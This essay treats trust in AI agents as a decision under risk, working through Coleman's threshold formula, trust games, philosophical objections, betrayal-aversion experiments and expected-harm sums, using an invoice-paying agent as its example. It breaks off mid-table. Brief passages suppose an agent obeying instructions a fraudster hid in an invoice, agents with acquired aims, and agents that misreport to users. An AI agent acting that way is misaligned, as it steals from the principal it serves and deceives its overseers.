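# Trust in AI agents as a decision: when the expected benefit of relying on one exceeds the expected harm

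## The definition and its arithmetic

Trust in an AI agent can be treated as a decision under risk, in which a person or organisation relies on the agent when the benefit they expect from doing so exceeds the harm they expect if it fails or betrays them. Suppose a company has to pay a supplier's €10,000 invoice. A clerk can check and pay it, which takes about €12 of the clerk's time, or an AI agent can pay it unsupervised for a fee of €2. The company saves €10 if the agent gets it right but loses money, perhaps a great deal, if the agent pays the invoice twice. It has to decide whether the saving is worth that risk.

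Firms have started to face this choice with real money. In October 2026, Visa announced a pilot with the business-payment companies BILL and Billtrust in which agents start and complete invoice payments without a person authenticating them, as Smith reported in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*. The buyer still approves the invoices before the agent pays them, and payment controls tie the agent to the approved instruction, according to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*. Customers also seem cautious. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses by PYMNTS Intelligence and Velera, only 21% said they would like an AI supplied by their bank or other financial institution to pay invoices for them, while 31% would like it to track what they spend and owe, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier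 Portals*.

### Agents, reliance and chance

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) connected to tools such as a payment system or an email account, so it can make payments and send or delete emails as well as answer questions. When software only makes recommendations, the user has to judge whether its output is correct. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observes that when software acts, the user must also judge whether it should have taken the action at all. An agent that pays the right amount to the right supplier has still failed if the company was disputing the bill.

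The principal is whoever decides whether to rely on the agent, here the company. Reliance means letting an outcome depend on what the agent does. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes this kind of dependence as a gamble, because the one who depends can only wait for the result and cannot compel it. Reliance is behaviour, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) separates it from trust because people sometimes rely on a system they trust little or not at all. Trustworthiness is how the agent will actually behave, whatever anyone believes about it. Philosophers dispute whether a favourable calculation counts as trust, but the company has to decide about its invoice either way.

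"Betrayal" can be used broadly for any failure that harms a principal who relied on the agent, or narrowly for only those failures that serve an aim opposed to the principal's. The arithmetic requires only the broad sense, because a €10,000 loss costs the company the same whether the agent was confused or deliberately worked against it.

Language models are stochastic, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An agent's actions are produced the same way, because an instruction to pay is also text. An agent that handles an invoice properly in one run may therefore pay it twice in another because of a single different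 draw. One good run isn't enough to judge whether the agent can pay invoices. The company needs to know how often it pays them correctly, so the definition has to include a probability.

### Coleman's condition

The formula comes from the American sociologist James Coleman, who devoted chapter 5 of *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) to relations of trust. Write p for the probability that the trusted party does what the principal relies on it to do. Write G for the gain, meaning how much better off reliance leaves the principal if all goes well, and L for the loss, meaning how much worse off it leaves the principal if things go badly. Coleman's principal relies when

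pG > (1 − p)L

The left side is the expected benefit, the gain multiplied by the chance of getting it. The right side is the expected harm when there is only one way to fail. When there are several, the expected harm is the sum of each failure's probability times its damage. The definition of trust as "the benefit of reliance exceeding the risk of betrayal" is best read as this inequality in words. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) uses similar phrasing, saying that because betrayal is possible, whoever trusts must determine whether doing so is an acceptable risk.

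A principal usually wants to know how reliable the agent has to be, which means solving for p:

- Multiply out the right-hand side: pG > L − pL.
- Add pL to both sides: pG + pL > L, or p(G + L) > L.
- Divide by G + L, which is positive: p > L / (G + L).

The threshold probability is L / (G + L). Relying on the agent brings a net gain on average above this threshold and a net loss below it. At the threshold, the principal has no reason to prefer relying on the agent or not. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so doubling both doesn't change it.

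In the invoice example, G is €10, the clerk's €12 less the agent's €2 fee. Suppose the agent pays the invoice twice and the supplier returns the second payment after €100 worth of emails and bank charges. The company has then spent €102 instead of the clerk's €12, so L is €90. If the supplier has gone bankrupt and the company never recovers the second €10,000, it has spent €10,002 and L is €9,990.

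| Loss relative to gain | Threshold probability | Failure rate at the threshold | Invoice example (G = €10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = G | 50% | 1 in 2 | A mistake that costs €20 to put right, L = €10 |
| L = 9G | 90% | 1 in 10 | A double payment that the company recovers, L = €90 |
| L = 999G | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | A double payment that it never recovers, L = €9,990 |

The third column matters most, because raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% adds only about ten points but requires the agent to fail a hundred times less often. In office work, the possible loss is often much larger than the gain, as when an agent saves a few minutes per task but has access to an account worth far more than that time.

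Coleman had worked out the condition some years before the book, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a paper in the 1981/82 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin. His lead example is also a payment. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his repaired ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, without any paperwork. He stood to lose £200,000 of the bank's money and to gain some interest and the shipowner's future business.

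Coleman compares the manager to someone deciding whether to place a bet. His rule is to trust if p / (1 − p), the odds of winning, exceeds L / G. Rearranging this gives the smallest gain that would justify the risk. If the manager had put the chance of repayment at 99%, the business would have needed to be worth about £2,020 to Hambros. At 99.9%, it would have needed to be worth about £200.

Coleman noticed that people know these quantities to different degrees. They often know the loss (here £200,000), have a vaguer idea of the gain, and know the probability least. The manager described an equation with "one unknown quantity: Will it work out?" The order changes somewhat with an AI agent, because the company can calculate the gain from its payroll and the agent's price list. The probability is still hard to know, and the loss may be too, because an agent with access to a payment system can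 do things that nobody included when estimating L.

By the same analysis, information is worth seeking when it could move the estimate of p across the threshold or settle which side of the threshold the true value is on. If a company needs p to be at least 90% and is already confident that it is between 97% and 99%, a test that narrows the range won't help with this decision. If its range is 85% to 95%, the same test could be very useful.

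### What the gain and loss are measured against

G and L are differences, and the right baseline for both is the best thing the principal could do without relying on the agent in the way proposed. Using zero as the baseline, or a bad option that nobody would choose, can reverse the answer.

In the earlier example of the recoverable double payment, a company that leaves the agent unsupervised spends €2 if all goes well and €102 if not. The rows below differ only in what the agent is compared with.

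| Alternative to unsupervised payment | Cost of the alternative | G | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the invoice unpaid and take the late fees | €62 | €60 | €40 | 40% |
| Have the clerk pay it by hand | €12 | €10 | €90 | 90% |
| Have the agent prepare the payment and the clerk approve it | €6 | €4 | €96 | 96% |

The last row assumes that the clerk's glance catches every mistake, which is optimistic. G and L add up to €100 each time because their sum is the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. A better alternative lowers the gain and raises the loss by the same amount, so the threshold rises. A salesman whose alternative is unpaid invoices needs the agent to succeed only two times in five. A company that already has a cheap, supervised way of working should require 96%, and more if a better alternative comes along, even though the agent hasn't changed.

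The economist Harvey James raised a related objection to Coleman in *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001). He objected that models of this kind end when someone declines to trust, although real people can insure, monitor, offer rewards or go to court instead. In his own model, the principal's other option is to monitor the agent at a cost. Measuring G and L against the best alternative meets most of this objection, since monitoring is then one of the options that can set the baseline. Another of his objections still applies, which is that the formula takes p as given and doesn't explain how the principal arrives at it. We can use the formula to calculate how high p must be, but not to estimate p itself.

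### The trust game

Economists and sociologists often model the same decision as a two-player game, in which a principal moves first and a trustee moves only if the principal lets it. Raub (2017) gives an experimental version in *Rational Models*. Eve holds 20 points, which she can keep or pass to Adam. If she passes them, the experimenter triples them to 60, and Adam then either splits the 60 equally with Eve or keeps everything.

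```
Eve (principal)
 |
 |-- withholds trust ................ Eve 20, Adam 0
 |
 |-- places trust --> Adam (trustee)
                       |
                       |-- honours it .... Eve 30, Adam 30
                       |
                       |-- abuses it ..... Eve 0,  Adam 60
```

Call Eve's three payoffs W (trust withheld), H (trust honoured) and B (trust betrayed), with H greater than W and W greater than B. If she thinks Adam will honour her trust with probability p, then placing it is worth pH + (1 − p)B to her on average, and withholding it is worth W. She should place it when

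pH + (1 − p)B > W

Subtracting B from both sides gives p(H − B) > W − B, so p > (W − B) / (H − B). For Eve, the threshold is 20/30, or two thirds. This is Coleman's threshold in different notation. Her loss from misplaced trust, W − B, is L, and her gain from well-placed trust, H − W, is G, so L + G = H − B. For the invoice, where W = −12, H = −2 and B = −102 euros, the threshold is 90/100.

The game also accounts for the other player's incentives. Adam gets 60 points by keeping everything and 30 by splitting, so if the two meet once and he cares only about points, he keeps everything. Eve can foresee this, so her p is zero and she keeps her 20 points. Both end up worse off than if she had trusted and he had shared. James recounts that the economist David Kreps saw repeated play as a way out, because it lets Adam earn a reputation worth protecting.

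The threshold carries over to AI agents because its derivation used only Eve's payoffs. The prediction of certain betrayal relies on Adam's payoffs, and an agent that pays invoices has no obvious use for 60 points. It might, however, have acquired its own aims in training or be following instructions that a fraudster inserted. Raub also considers only trustees who are tempted to abuse trust, not those who lack the competence to honour it. An analysis of AI agents has to include incompetence, because the risk that an agent will misread a purchase order lowers p, as does the risk that it will steal.

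Money is a fair measure of the payoffs only while the stakes are small for the principal. Coleman states his rule for someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk. For a firm with €8,000 in the bank, losing €10,000 would be much more than a thousand times as bad as losing €10, and its figure for L should reflect this. According to James, Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren made this adjustment in 1999 by stating the trust game's threshold in terms of utility (how much an outcome matters to the person) instead of money.

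### Before and after Coleman

By 1962 the psychologist Morton Deutsch had most of the elements of this definition. As Marsh (1994) recounts in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Deutsch says a person makes a trusting choice when they take a path that could turn out well or badly, believing that the outcome depends on someone else's behaviour and that the bad outcome is stronger than the good one. In Coleman's terms, L must be greater than G, so Deutsch applies "trust" only to decisions whose threshold is above 50%. Marsh thought this too strict and allowed the possible loss to be smaller than the possible gain.

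Deutsch later added a hypothesis about when people will make such a choice. It is Coleman's inequality with one more term, a constant K that Deutsch called the individual's security level:

pG > (1 − p)L + K

This assumes that the two outcomes' probabilities add up to one. The same steps as before give a threshold of (L + K) / (G + L). If the company requires a margin K of €5 per invoice before it will use an agent, the threshold for the recoverable double payment rises from 90% to 95%. At a margin of €10, equal to the whole gain, the threshold reaches 100% and no agent that ever fails can meet it. A manager who refuses an agent with good figures may therefore be consistent, because when the gain per task is small, a modest margin is enough to rule out every agent that ever fails.

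The sociologist Diego Gambetta uses "trust" to mean the probability in the formula. *Can We Trust Trust?* (1988) defines it as one party's subjective probability that another will perform an action that matters to the first party and that it can't check beforehand. Under this definition, two companies can trust an agent equally, say at 95%, but only one may rely on it because the other has more to lose. Coleman ties trust to the decision instead. The difference is mostly in vocabulary, but it causes confusion when a survey finds that people "trust" a system and readers can't tell whether those people think it's reliable or would let it pay their bills.

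In his doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, Marsh set out to make trust something a program could compute. His artificial agents estimate how far they trust another agent in a particular situation and cooperate when that estimate passes a cooperation threshold, which depends on matters such as risk and the other agent's competence. He tested the scheme on simple programs in a simulated playground. People are now the ones deciding whether to trust machines, but the approach has lasted. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) still cites Marsh for the idea of trust-based decisions under uncertainty. *The Confidence Game* (2026) presents a mathematical model of delegation to AI agents that may misreport to their users, in which a user hands over a task if her belief about the agent clears a cut-off.

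*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest definition for AI in particular. A person trusts an AI model if she believes it can keep to a "contract" and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract states the behaviour she expects, and Jacovi and colleagues insist that it be explicit. Coleman's formula also needs a contract, although he doesn't put it that way, because the probability of success, p, has no meaning until someone defines success. For the invoice agent, the contract might be that it pays each approved invoice once, in full, to the account on file, by the due date. If the contract left out the due date, p would rise even though the agent hadn't improved.

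Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust requires perceived risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* similarly says that a guarantee would remove the need for trust. But the formula can be applied even without risk. When L is zero, the calculation is trivial because the threshold is zero and any agent that ever succeeds passes.

Their most useful distinction here is between warranted and unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose secretly making the system better or worse and checking whether the user's trust changes. Trust produced by an attractive interface won't change. Unwarranted trust can still satisfy Coleman's condition, because p, G and L are all the principal's own estimates. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes exploit this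 by telling stories that turn the drawback of recruiting friends and family into a benefit, until joining looks rational by the recruit's own estimates.

Overestimating the invoice agent's success rate can lead the company to rely on it at a loss. Suppose the company believes the agent succeeds 95% of the time, but the true rate is 85%, and every failure is a recoverable double payment. Because 95% is above the 90% threshold, the company relies on the agent and expects to gain €5 per invoice (0.95 × €10 − 0.05 × €90). At the true rate, it loses an average of €5 per invoice (0.85 × €10 − 0.15 × €90 = −€5). Over a thousand invoices, that is an expected loss of €5,000 instead of the €5,000 gain the company had calculated.

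## Whether a favourable calculation amounts to trust

Coleman's condition identifies when a company can expect to gain more than it loses by relying on its invoice agent. Many philosophers would deny that a company relying on the agent for this reason also trusts it. If they are right, the definition describes sensible reliance but leaves out whatever makes trust different.

### Disappointment and betrayal

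The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, whereas someone who trusts a friend can be betrayed. Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", which Ferrario quotes in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

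Baier's other examples of reliance without trust include the blackmailer, the kidnapper and the terrorist, as Simpson (2023) recounts in *The Value of Trust*. These examples count against Coleman's condition. Suppose a blackmailer would gain €10,000 if his victim pays and lose the equivalent of €40,000 if she goes to the police. His threshold is 80%. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that she will pay, he satisfies the condition, but hardly anyone would say that he trusts her.

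Requiring that the principal also count on the other party's good will doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Richard Holton gives the counterexample of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Good will also seems unnecessary in some cases. Ferrario points out that people at work often trust a colleague's competence with little thought for her motives. He concludes that every definition of trust as reliance plus some extra condition works for a few typical cases and fails elsewhere.

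Simpson thinks the calculation is incomplete for a different reason. He argues that if trust mattered only for what it gets done, we could judge its value entirely by its effectiveness. But threats and deceit sometimes work better than trust, and we still lose something by choosing them, because we treat the other person as a tool. He also imagines an egoist who cares about other people only as far as they affect her. She can accept every practical argument for trusting others and still be cut off from them, so trust must have some value that those arguments don't cover. Even so, the main thesis of his book is that trust, which he thinks takes several forms, should normally follow the evidence about who is trustworthy.

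Much of what Simpson says the calculation misses does not apply when the other party is an AI agent. A clerk whose manager rechecks every payment may feel insulted, and morale at the company may fall. As far as anyone can tell, the only drawback of running the same checks on an invoice agent is the time they take.

### Trust and risk-taking

The economist Oliver Williamson objected in 1993 that people who calculate in this way are taking risks, and that calling it trust only adds confusion. He kept the word for close personal relations, such as those with family, friends and lovers, in which people largely refrain from calculating. By this standard, the Hambros manager who sent £200,000 to Amsterdam made a loan he judged to be a good risk.

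He may be right about the word, since replacing "trust" with "rely on" in Coleman's condition leaves every threshold the same. But "trust" could still be a useful term if it referred to a particular reason for the principal's high estimate of p. The political scientist Russell Hardin used it that way. On his account, which he called encapsulated interest, I trust you when I believe that you have an interest of your own in serving mine. Hardin also criticised treating trust as a gamble or a risky investment, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser note in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004).

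Suppose the clerk and the agent each pay 95% of invoices correctly. The clerk is careful partly because she wants to keep her job, so if the company learns that she is leaving on Friday, it has a reason to lower its estimate of her accuracy. The agent has no job to lose, so learning that its contract ends on Friday would give the company no reason to change its estimate. The agent's vendor does have something to lose, because it wants the company to renew the contract. On Hardin's account, the company might trust the clerk and the vendor while merely relying on the agent.

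Williamson could reply that a company that reasons about the clerk's interests is still calculating, and he would be right. Hardin abandons the idea that trust and calculation exclude each other. He adds to Coleman's formula a claim about the source of p, which helps show what would make p fall.

### Deciding and believing

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, has a more basic complaint about phrases such as "I decided to trust her". In *On Trust*, a post on the LessWrong forum, he argues that beliefs shouldn't involve deciding. A person's prior opinion and evidence together settle what she should believe, and she makes decisions later, when she works out what to do. If someone says "trust me" and you change your belief merely because he asked, something has probably gone wrong.

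Wentworth then looks for a reading on which the phrase makes sense. His best guess is that trust works like an unwritten contract in which Alice commits to telling you true things, you commit to believing her, and you punish her if she turns out to be wrong. The threat gives her a reason to be accurate, so you can believe her more than you otherwise would. He thinks this is rarely a good arrangement:

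- It helps only if Alice would tell the truth under the contract and not otherwise. Many people can't keep such a contract, because they don't know which of their claims are false.
- Nobody spells out the terms, and both proving a claim false and punishing someone for it take work.
- If Alice later discovers her mistake, she has a reason to hide it.

Several readers replied that trust is an action. One defined it as willingness to be vulnerable. If you think there is a 95% chance that someone is on your side, you can choose a plan that helps you if they are and hurts you if they aren't, or you can choose a safer plan. Your belief is the same either way. Another reader pointed to security engineering, where a trusted component is one that can break the system's security guarantees. In this sense, "we trust the agent" means that the company has given it access to the bank account, whether or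 not that was wise.

Coleman's formula separates belief from decision, because p should come only from evidence about the agent. A manager who "decides to trust" the agent because she would like to save €10 an invoice has let G influence p. People are a partial exception. As Simpson observes, someone who accepts your trust may see it as a reason to be trustworthy, in which case trusting them raises p. A company would need to test whether an invoice agent responds this way, rather than assume it does.

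### Whether an AI agent can be trusted at all

The strictest philosophers hold that nobody can trust an AI system, however good its record. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted people to establish a relationship of trust with AI. Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to have feelings, and others require that we can hold it responsible for what it does. AI meets neither requirement. It does satisfy "rational" accounts, which include calculations like Coleman's, but *In AI We Trust* argues that these accounts describe reliance and that calling it trust diverts responsibility from the people who should bear it. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues that trust has a specific function that it cannot serve when people use AI. Telling a colleague that you are counting on her can make her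 try harder, but telling a navigation app the same thing does not change its directions.

These arguments begin with trust between people and conclude that AI lacks something such trust requires. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reject that starting point in *Trust does not need to be human*. Responding to a similar argument about medical AI, they say that we can discuss trust in such systems once we stop assuming that trust applies only between humans. *Intentional machines* also defends trust in medical AI, against the charges that the idea is confused and that it is dangerous.

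Ferrario's later, pragmatic account starts from the idea that people want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, which means acting on the system's output when it is right and on their own judgement when it is wrong. They also want their reliance to be efficient and based on the system's real capabilities. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues rely on the system equally appropriately, but Bob rereads its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. For Ferrario, this means Bob trusts the system less than his colleagues do. He treats trust as a measure of how efficiently someone relies appropriately on a system, and it rises when that person puts less effort into checking or grows more confident in the system.

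On this account, researchers can measure trust without asking what an AI system feels, but some of the results are odd. Ferrario holds that any reliance involves some degree of trust, so the blackmailer does trust his victim. Following earlier work with Loi and Viganò, he also holds that trust rises with the expected gain, other things equal. If the clerk's time became more expensive and the saving per invoice doubled, the company would trust the agent more on this measure, even though the agent would be no more reliable. Ferrario says that nobody has yet systematically tested the quantitative version against data.

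Ordinary speakers seem to use "trust" more broadly than Ryan does. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This doesn't refute Ryan, since people can be confused about what they are dealing with, but it does mean that people would have to change how they talk to follow his restriction.

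We might make more progress by asking what the concept of trust is for. Reserving it for people makes sense if its purpose is to help us manage them, since our trust can motivate them, but it applies to software too if its purpose is to help us decide where we can be less vigilant. Reserving it for people also has a drawback, because if software isn't the kind of thing we can trust, we can't distrust it either. The company could decline to use an agent whose vendor's interests conflicted with its own, but it couldn't properly say that it distrusted the agent. Ryan's worry about responsibility is a reason to reserve trust for people, since a company that talks of trusting its agent may forget to ask what the vendor owes it when a payment goes wrong.

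### What the narrow sense of betrayal changes

The distinction between kinds of betrayal matters more in practice than the dispute over the word "trust". An agent that pays twice because of a random error betrays the company only in the broad sense of harming it. An agent that follows instructions a fraudster hid in an invoice and sends him the money also betrays the company in the narrow sense, because the failure serves someone working against the company, even if the agent has no such aim itself.

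This difference has no separate term in the formula, but it affects both L and p. A fraudster will choose an account the company can't recover the money from, so each theft costs about €9,990, compared with €90 for a recoverable double payment. At a success rate of 95%, the expected gain of €5 per invoice would become an expected loss of €490 if every failure were a theft (0.95 × €10 − 0.05 × €9,990). One theft in place of a recoverable mistake per 1,980 invoices would be enough to eliminate the gain.

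The company also has to read the agent's record differently. If mistakes are accidents and the invoices stay much the same, last month's failure rate is a fair guide to next month's. But someone who wants the money can wait for a large invoice, so a clean record on small ones is weaker evidence.

The company should also respond differently to each kind of failure. After an accidental double payment, it might add a check for duplicates and carry on. After a theft, it should stop the agent's other work until it knows what happened, because the same instructions may have affected other payments. The law makes a similar distinction in dealings between people. Bohnet and Zeckhauser note that parties to a contract can exclude liability for accidental wrongs but not for intentional harm.

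### How people decide in experiments

If people follow Coleman's condition, they should trust more often when trusting pays better. Bolle and Kaehler (2006) tested this prediction in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*. They assumed that people's expectations about their partners are right on average. They could not confirm the prediction when they pooled earlier trust experiments, but their own experiment, which used a wider range of payoffs, supported it. A narrow range makes such a pattern hard to detect, so the second result seems more informative, although it comes from a single experiment.

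Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren had also varied the payoffs in a trust game. Bohnet and Zeckhauser report that the threshold probability and the trustee's temptation, meaning how much he could gain by abusing trust, both strongly affected whether people trusted. Coleman's formula has no term for temptation, but temptation affects p, as it did when Eve considered Adam's payoffs.

These studies show that people respond to the threshold, but not whether they set it correctly. Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested this by asking participants for the lowest chance of success at which they would give up a sure $10 for an option that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. In Coleman's terms, the gain G is $5 and the loss L is $2, so someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should accept any chance of success above 2/7, or about 29%.

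The researchers ran three versions with 145 students. In the trust game, another participant chose whether to take $15 and leave the first player $15 or take $22 and leave $8. In the second version, a draw of marbles from an urn decided between the same two outcomes, and the other participant only received the money. The third version also used the urn but had no second participant.

| What decided the outcome | People deciding | Average minimum chance | Median minimum chance |
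|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31 | 54% | 50% |
| Chance, with another person receiving money | 29 | 32% | 29% |
| Chance, with nobody else involved | 25 | 37% | 30% |

Participants took the risk if the true chance of success was at least the minimum they had named, and otherwise they received $10. Their answer couldn't change the true chance, so they had a good reason to answer honestly. The method also separates the chance of success people require from the chance they expect. Someone who thinks strangers are usually dishonest could refuse to trust them in an ordinary trust game for that reason alone, but here she only has to say how honest they would need to be.

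The gap between 54% and 32% was statistically significant. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal aversion, meaning that a bad outcome feels worse when another person chose it. We can roughly estimate the size of this effect in dollars by treating each average as one person's threshold. A threshold of 32% implies a loss of about $2.35 and a threshold of 54% a loss of about $5.87, so participants acted as if betrayal added about $3.50 to their loss, although only $2 was at risk.

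The same numbers fit other explanations. Participants may have disliked giving up control to another person, even one who behaved well. That dislike has the same form as Deutsch's security level K, and a value of about $1.54 would produce the same gap. Participants may also have disliked judging a stranger or depending on someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that their data can't separate these possibilities. They favour betrayal aversion because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had taken a high wage and shirked, which a dislike of losing control wouldn't explain.

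The effect extends beyond American students. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran similar games in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and people again generally demanded better odds of a good outcome when another person, rather than chance, decided it. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. This counts against the idea that trusting another person is just taking a risk, at least as a description of how people behave. *On the Economics and Biology of Trust*, which adopts Coleman's definition, similarly concludes that beliefs about trustworthiness and attitudes to risk don't by themselves explain when people trust.

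### When the other party is an AI agent

An AI agent falls between the partner and the urn. A language model's output is partly random, like marbles drawn from an urn, but it answers emails and explains its choices much as a colleague would. *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article in which researchers at the business school summarise their own model, argues that trust depends on how much agency people see in the system. People who see little agency base their trust mostly on the system's designer, while those who see a lot base it on the system itself and expect to feel worse if it lets them down.

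Giving an AI system a name, a gender and a voice could therefore have opposite effects. It may raise the user's estimate of p by making the system seem capable and kind, but it may also raise L by making a failure feel like betrayal. The INSEAD model is theoretical, with no experiment of its own, and doesn't establish which effect is larger.

Testing it takes more than replacing the human partner in a trust game with an AI system. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so the game doesn't mean the same thing with an AI partner. A cleaner test would fix the true success rate and the payoffs, vary only how human the system appears, and ask participants for the lowest chance of success they would accept. Asking how much they trust the system wouldn't be enough, because attitudes and behaviour can differ. Everett and colleagues describe a study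 across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

### Whether aversion to betrayal belongs in L

Suppose the manager who approves the invoice agent would hate to see it pay an invoice twice, and would give €100 to avoid that feeling. If she counts that €100 as part of the harm, L for the recoverable double payment rises from €90 to €190, and the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time is then at the threshold, so its expected gain falls from €5 to zero, although the company's accounts would look the same.

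The case for counting the feeling of betrayal is that L measures how much worse off the principal is, and someone who feels betrayed is worse off. We don't usually dismiss people's grief or embarrassment as a miscalculation. The employers in the wage experiments gave up real money to punish cheats, so the feeling was strong enough to change how they spent it. The feeling may also be useful, since people who resent betrayal are harder to exploit and give their partners a reason to behave well.

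The case for treating aversion to betrayal as a bias is strongest when nobody is to blame for the failure. If a random draw caused the double payment, nobody chose to harm the company, and resentment won't prevent the next unlucky draw. A friendlier voice could raise the manager's threshold for relying on the agent without changing any payment. Counting betrayal as a separate harm also risks double counting. People may fear betrayal partly because a hostile partner can do more damage, and the company should already have included that damage in L.

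It also matters who bears the loss. The €10,000 belongs to the company, so a manager who turns down a profitable agent to spare her own feelings is giving up the company's money for her own benefit. Someone who lets an agent read her private messages is the principal and bears the loss herself. She has good reason to include a feeling of betrayal in L if she would still have it after learning exactly how a leak happened, but she should leave it out if it would fade once she learned that the cause was a software fault.

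When the fear of betrayal belongs in the calculation, it should be counted separately from a dislike of giving up control. The manager's €100 applies only when the agent fails, so its expected cost is €5 per invoice at a success rate of 95% and 10 cents at 99.9%. A dislike of giving up control does not change with the success rate. A more reliable agent can therefore overcome her fear of betrayal, but if she minds handing over the decision, she needs an arrangement that leaves some of it with her.

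## Writing down the benefits and harms for one task

Coleman's condition has one gain and one loss, but an agent that pays invoices can fail in several ways, and each has its own probability and cost. A principal can allow for this by writing the failures down. For a single task, the procedure is:

1. Fix the task and the agent's permissions.
2. Name the best alternative to relying on the agent.
3. Price the benefit against that alternative, net of what it costs to run and supervise the agent.
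4. List the ways the agent could fail.
5. Give each one a probability and a damage.
6. Multiply each probability by its damage and add up the results. The total is the expected harm.
7. Compare the expected harm with the expected benefit.

Engineers and insurers already work this way. Paté-Cornell's Hoover Institution report on quantitative risk analysis describes the same inputs: known failure scenarios, their probabilities and numerical values for their outcomes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring AI agents, starts from severity times probability times usage.

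### The task, the permissions and the alternative

Permissions come first because the possible harms depend on what the agent can reach as well as on what the principal asked it to do. Ozzie Gooen illustrates this in *Delegation Accounting* with Alice, who pays a courier called Bob $50 to deliver a $1,000 gem. Her expected loss from accidents and theft is $30. She then gives Bob a key to her office so that he can collect gems while she is out. The key adds $10 to her expected loss if Bob would notice only the gems, but more than $5,000 if he knows what her client list is worth to a competitor. Similarly, an agent that can search the whole accounts mailbox to find invoices can reach more than the invoices.

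Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that an insurer can price an agent's failures only if the agent has a defined role, with a fixed kind of task, bounded permissions and comparable records of past runs. The damage also depends on who is using the agent. In their simulation, charging every customer the same price made those with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The customers were invented, but the differences between them are a good reason for a principal not to use another firm's damage figures.

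A hypothetical company pays 10,000 supplier invoices a year, mostly for a few thousand dollars each, and is considering letting an agent read incoming invoices, match them to purchase orders and pay them from one bank account. The best alternative is a clerk, who costs $7 per invoice, including $6.50 for her time and an average of 50 cents for her mistakes. The agent's fee is $1 per invoice. Supervision costs another $2, which covers reading the agent's log, answering its questions and redoing any payment that staff stop in time. The company therefore gains $4 on each invoice the agent handles correctly.

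The estimates of benefit and harm must all be for the same principal. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system. In its illustrative values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and 14 to her employer's, while failure subtracts 6 and 12. Suppose the effort of doing the task lowers the worker's payoff by 4 and her employer's by 30% of that amount, and using the AI is free. Handing over the task without checking the result then raises the worker's payoff from 0.5 to 3.1 but lowers her employer's from 6.3 to 4.9. A clerk who wants to stop processing invoices may therefore be the wrong person to estimate the benefits and harms for the company.

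### The expected-harm sum

Gooen's framework, *Delegation Risk*, calls each way that relying on someone could cause damage a "harm mode". Its central formula adds them up:

Delegation risk = Σ P(harm mode) × damage(harm mode)

The sign Σ means "add up over all harm modes". *Core Concepts*, another page of the framework, gives the example of an employee who can write cheques. A clerical error has a probability of 1% and costs $1,000, so it adds $10 to the expected harm. An unauthorised payment (0.1%, $50,000) adds $50, and so does fraud (0.01%, $500,000). Fraud therefore adds five times as much as clerical error, although it is a hundred times less likely. The total expected harm is $110, which the employer can compare with the value of having someone to write cheques.

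Gooen wrote the framework over a few days with substantial help from the language model Claude, and *About This Site* describes its formulas and numbers as illustrative, not validated. The sum itself is standard, and *CENTRY* (2026) cites a similar definition of risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a combination of an event's likelihood and the magnitude of its consequences. A principal can safely use the formula but should replace the framework's numbers.

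For the invoice agent, the invented figures are as follows. The damages are measured against the clerk paying the invoice.

| Way of failing | Probability per invoice | Damage | Contribution to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small error, such as a late or short payment | 1 in 100 | $60 | $0.60 |
| Payment to a wrong account, never recovered | 1 in 2,000 | $3,000 | $1.50 |
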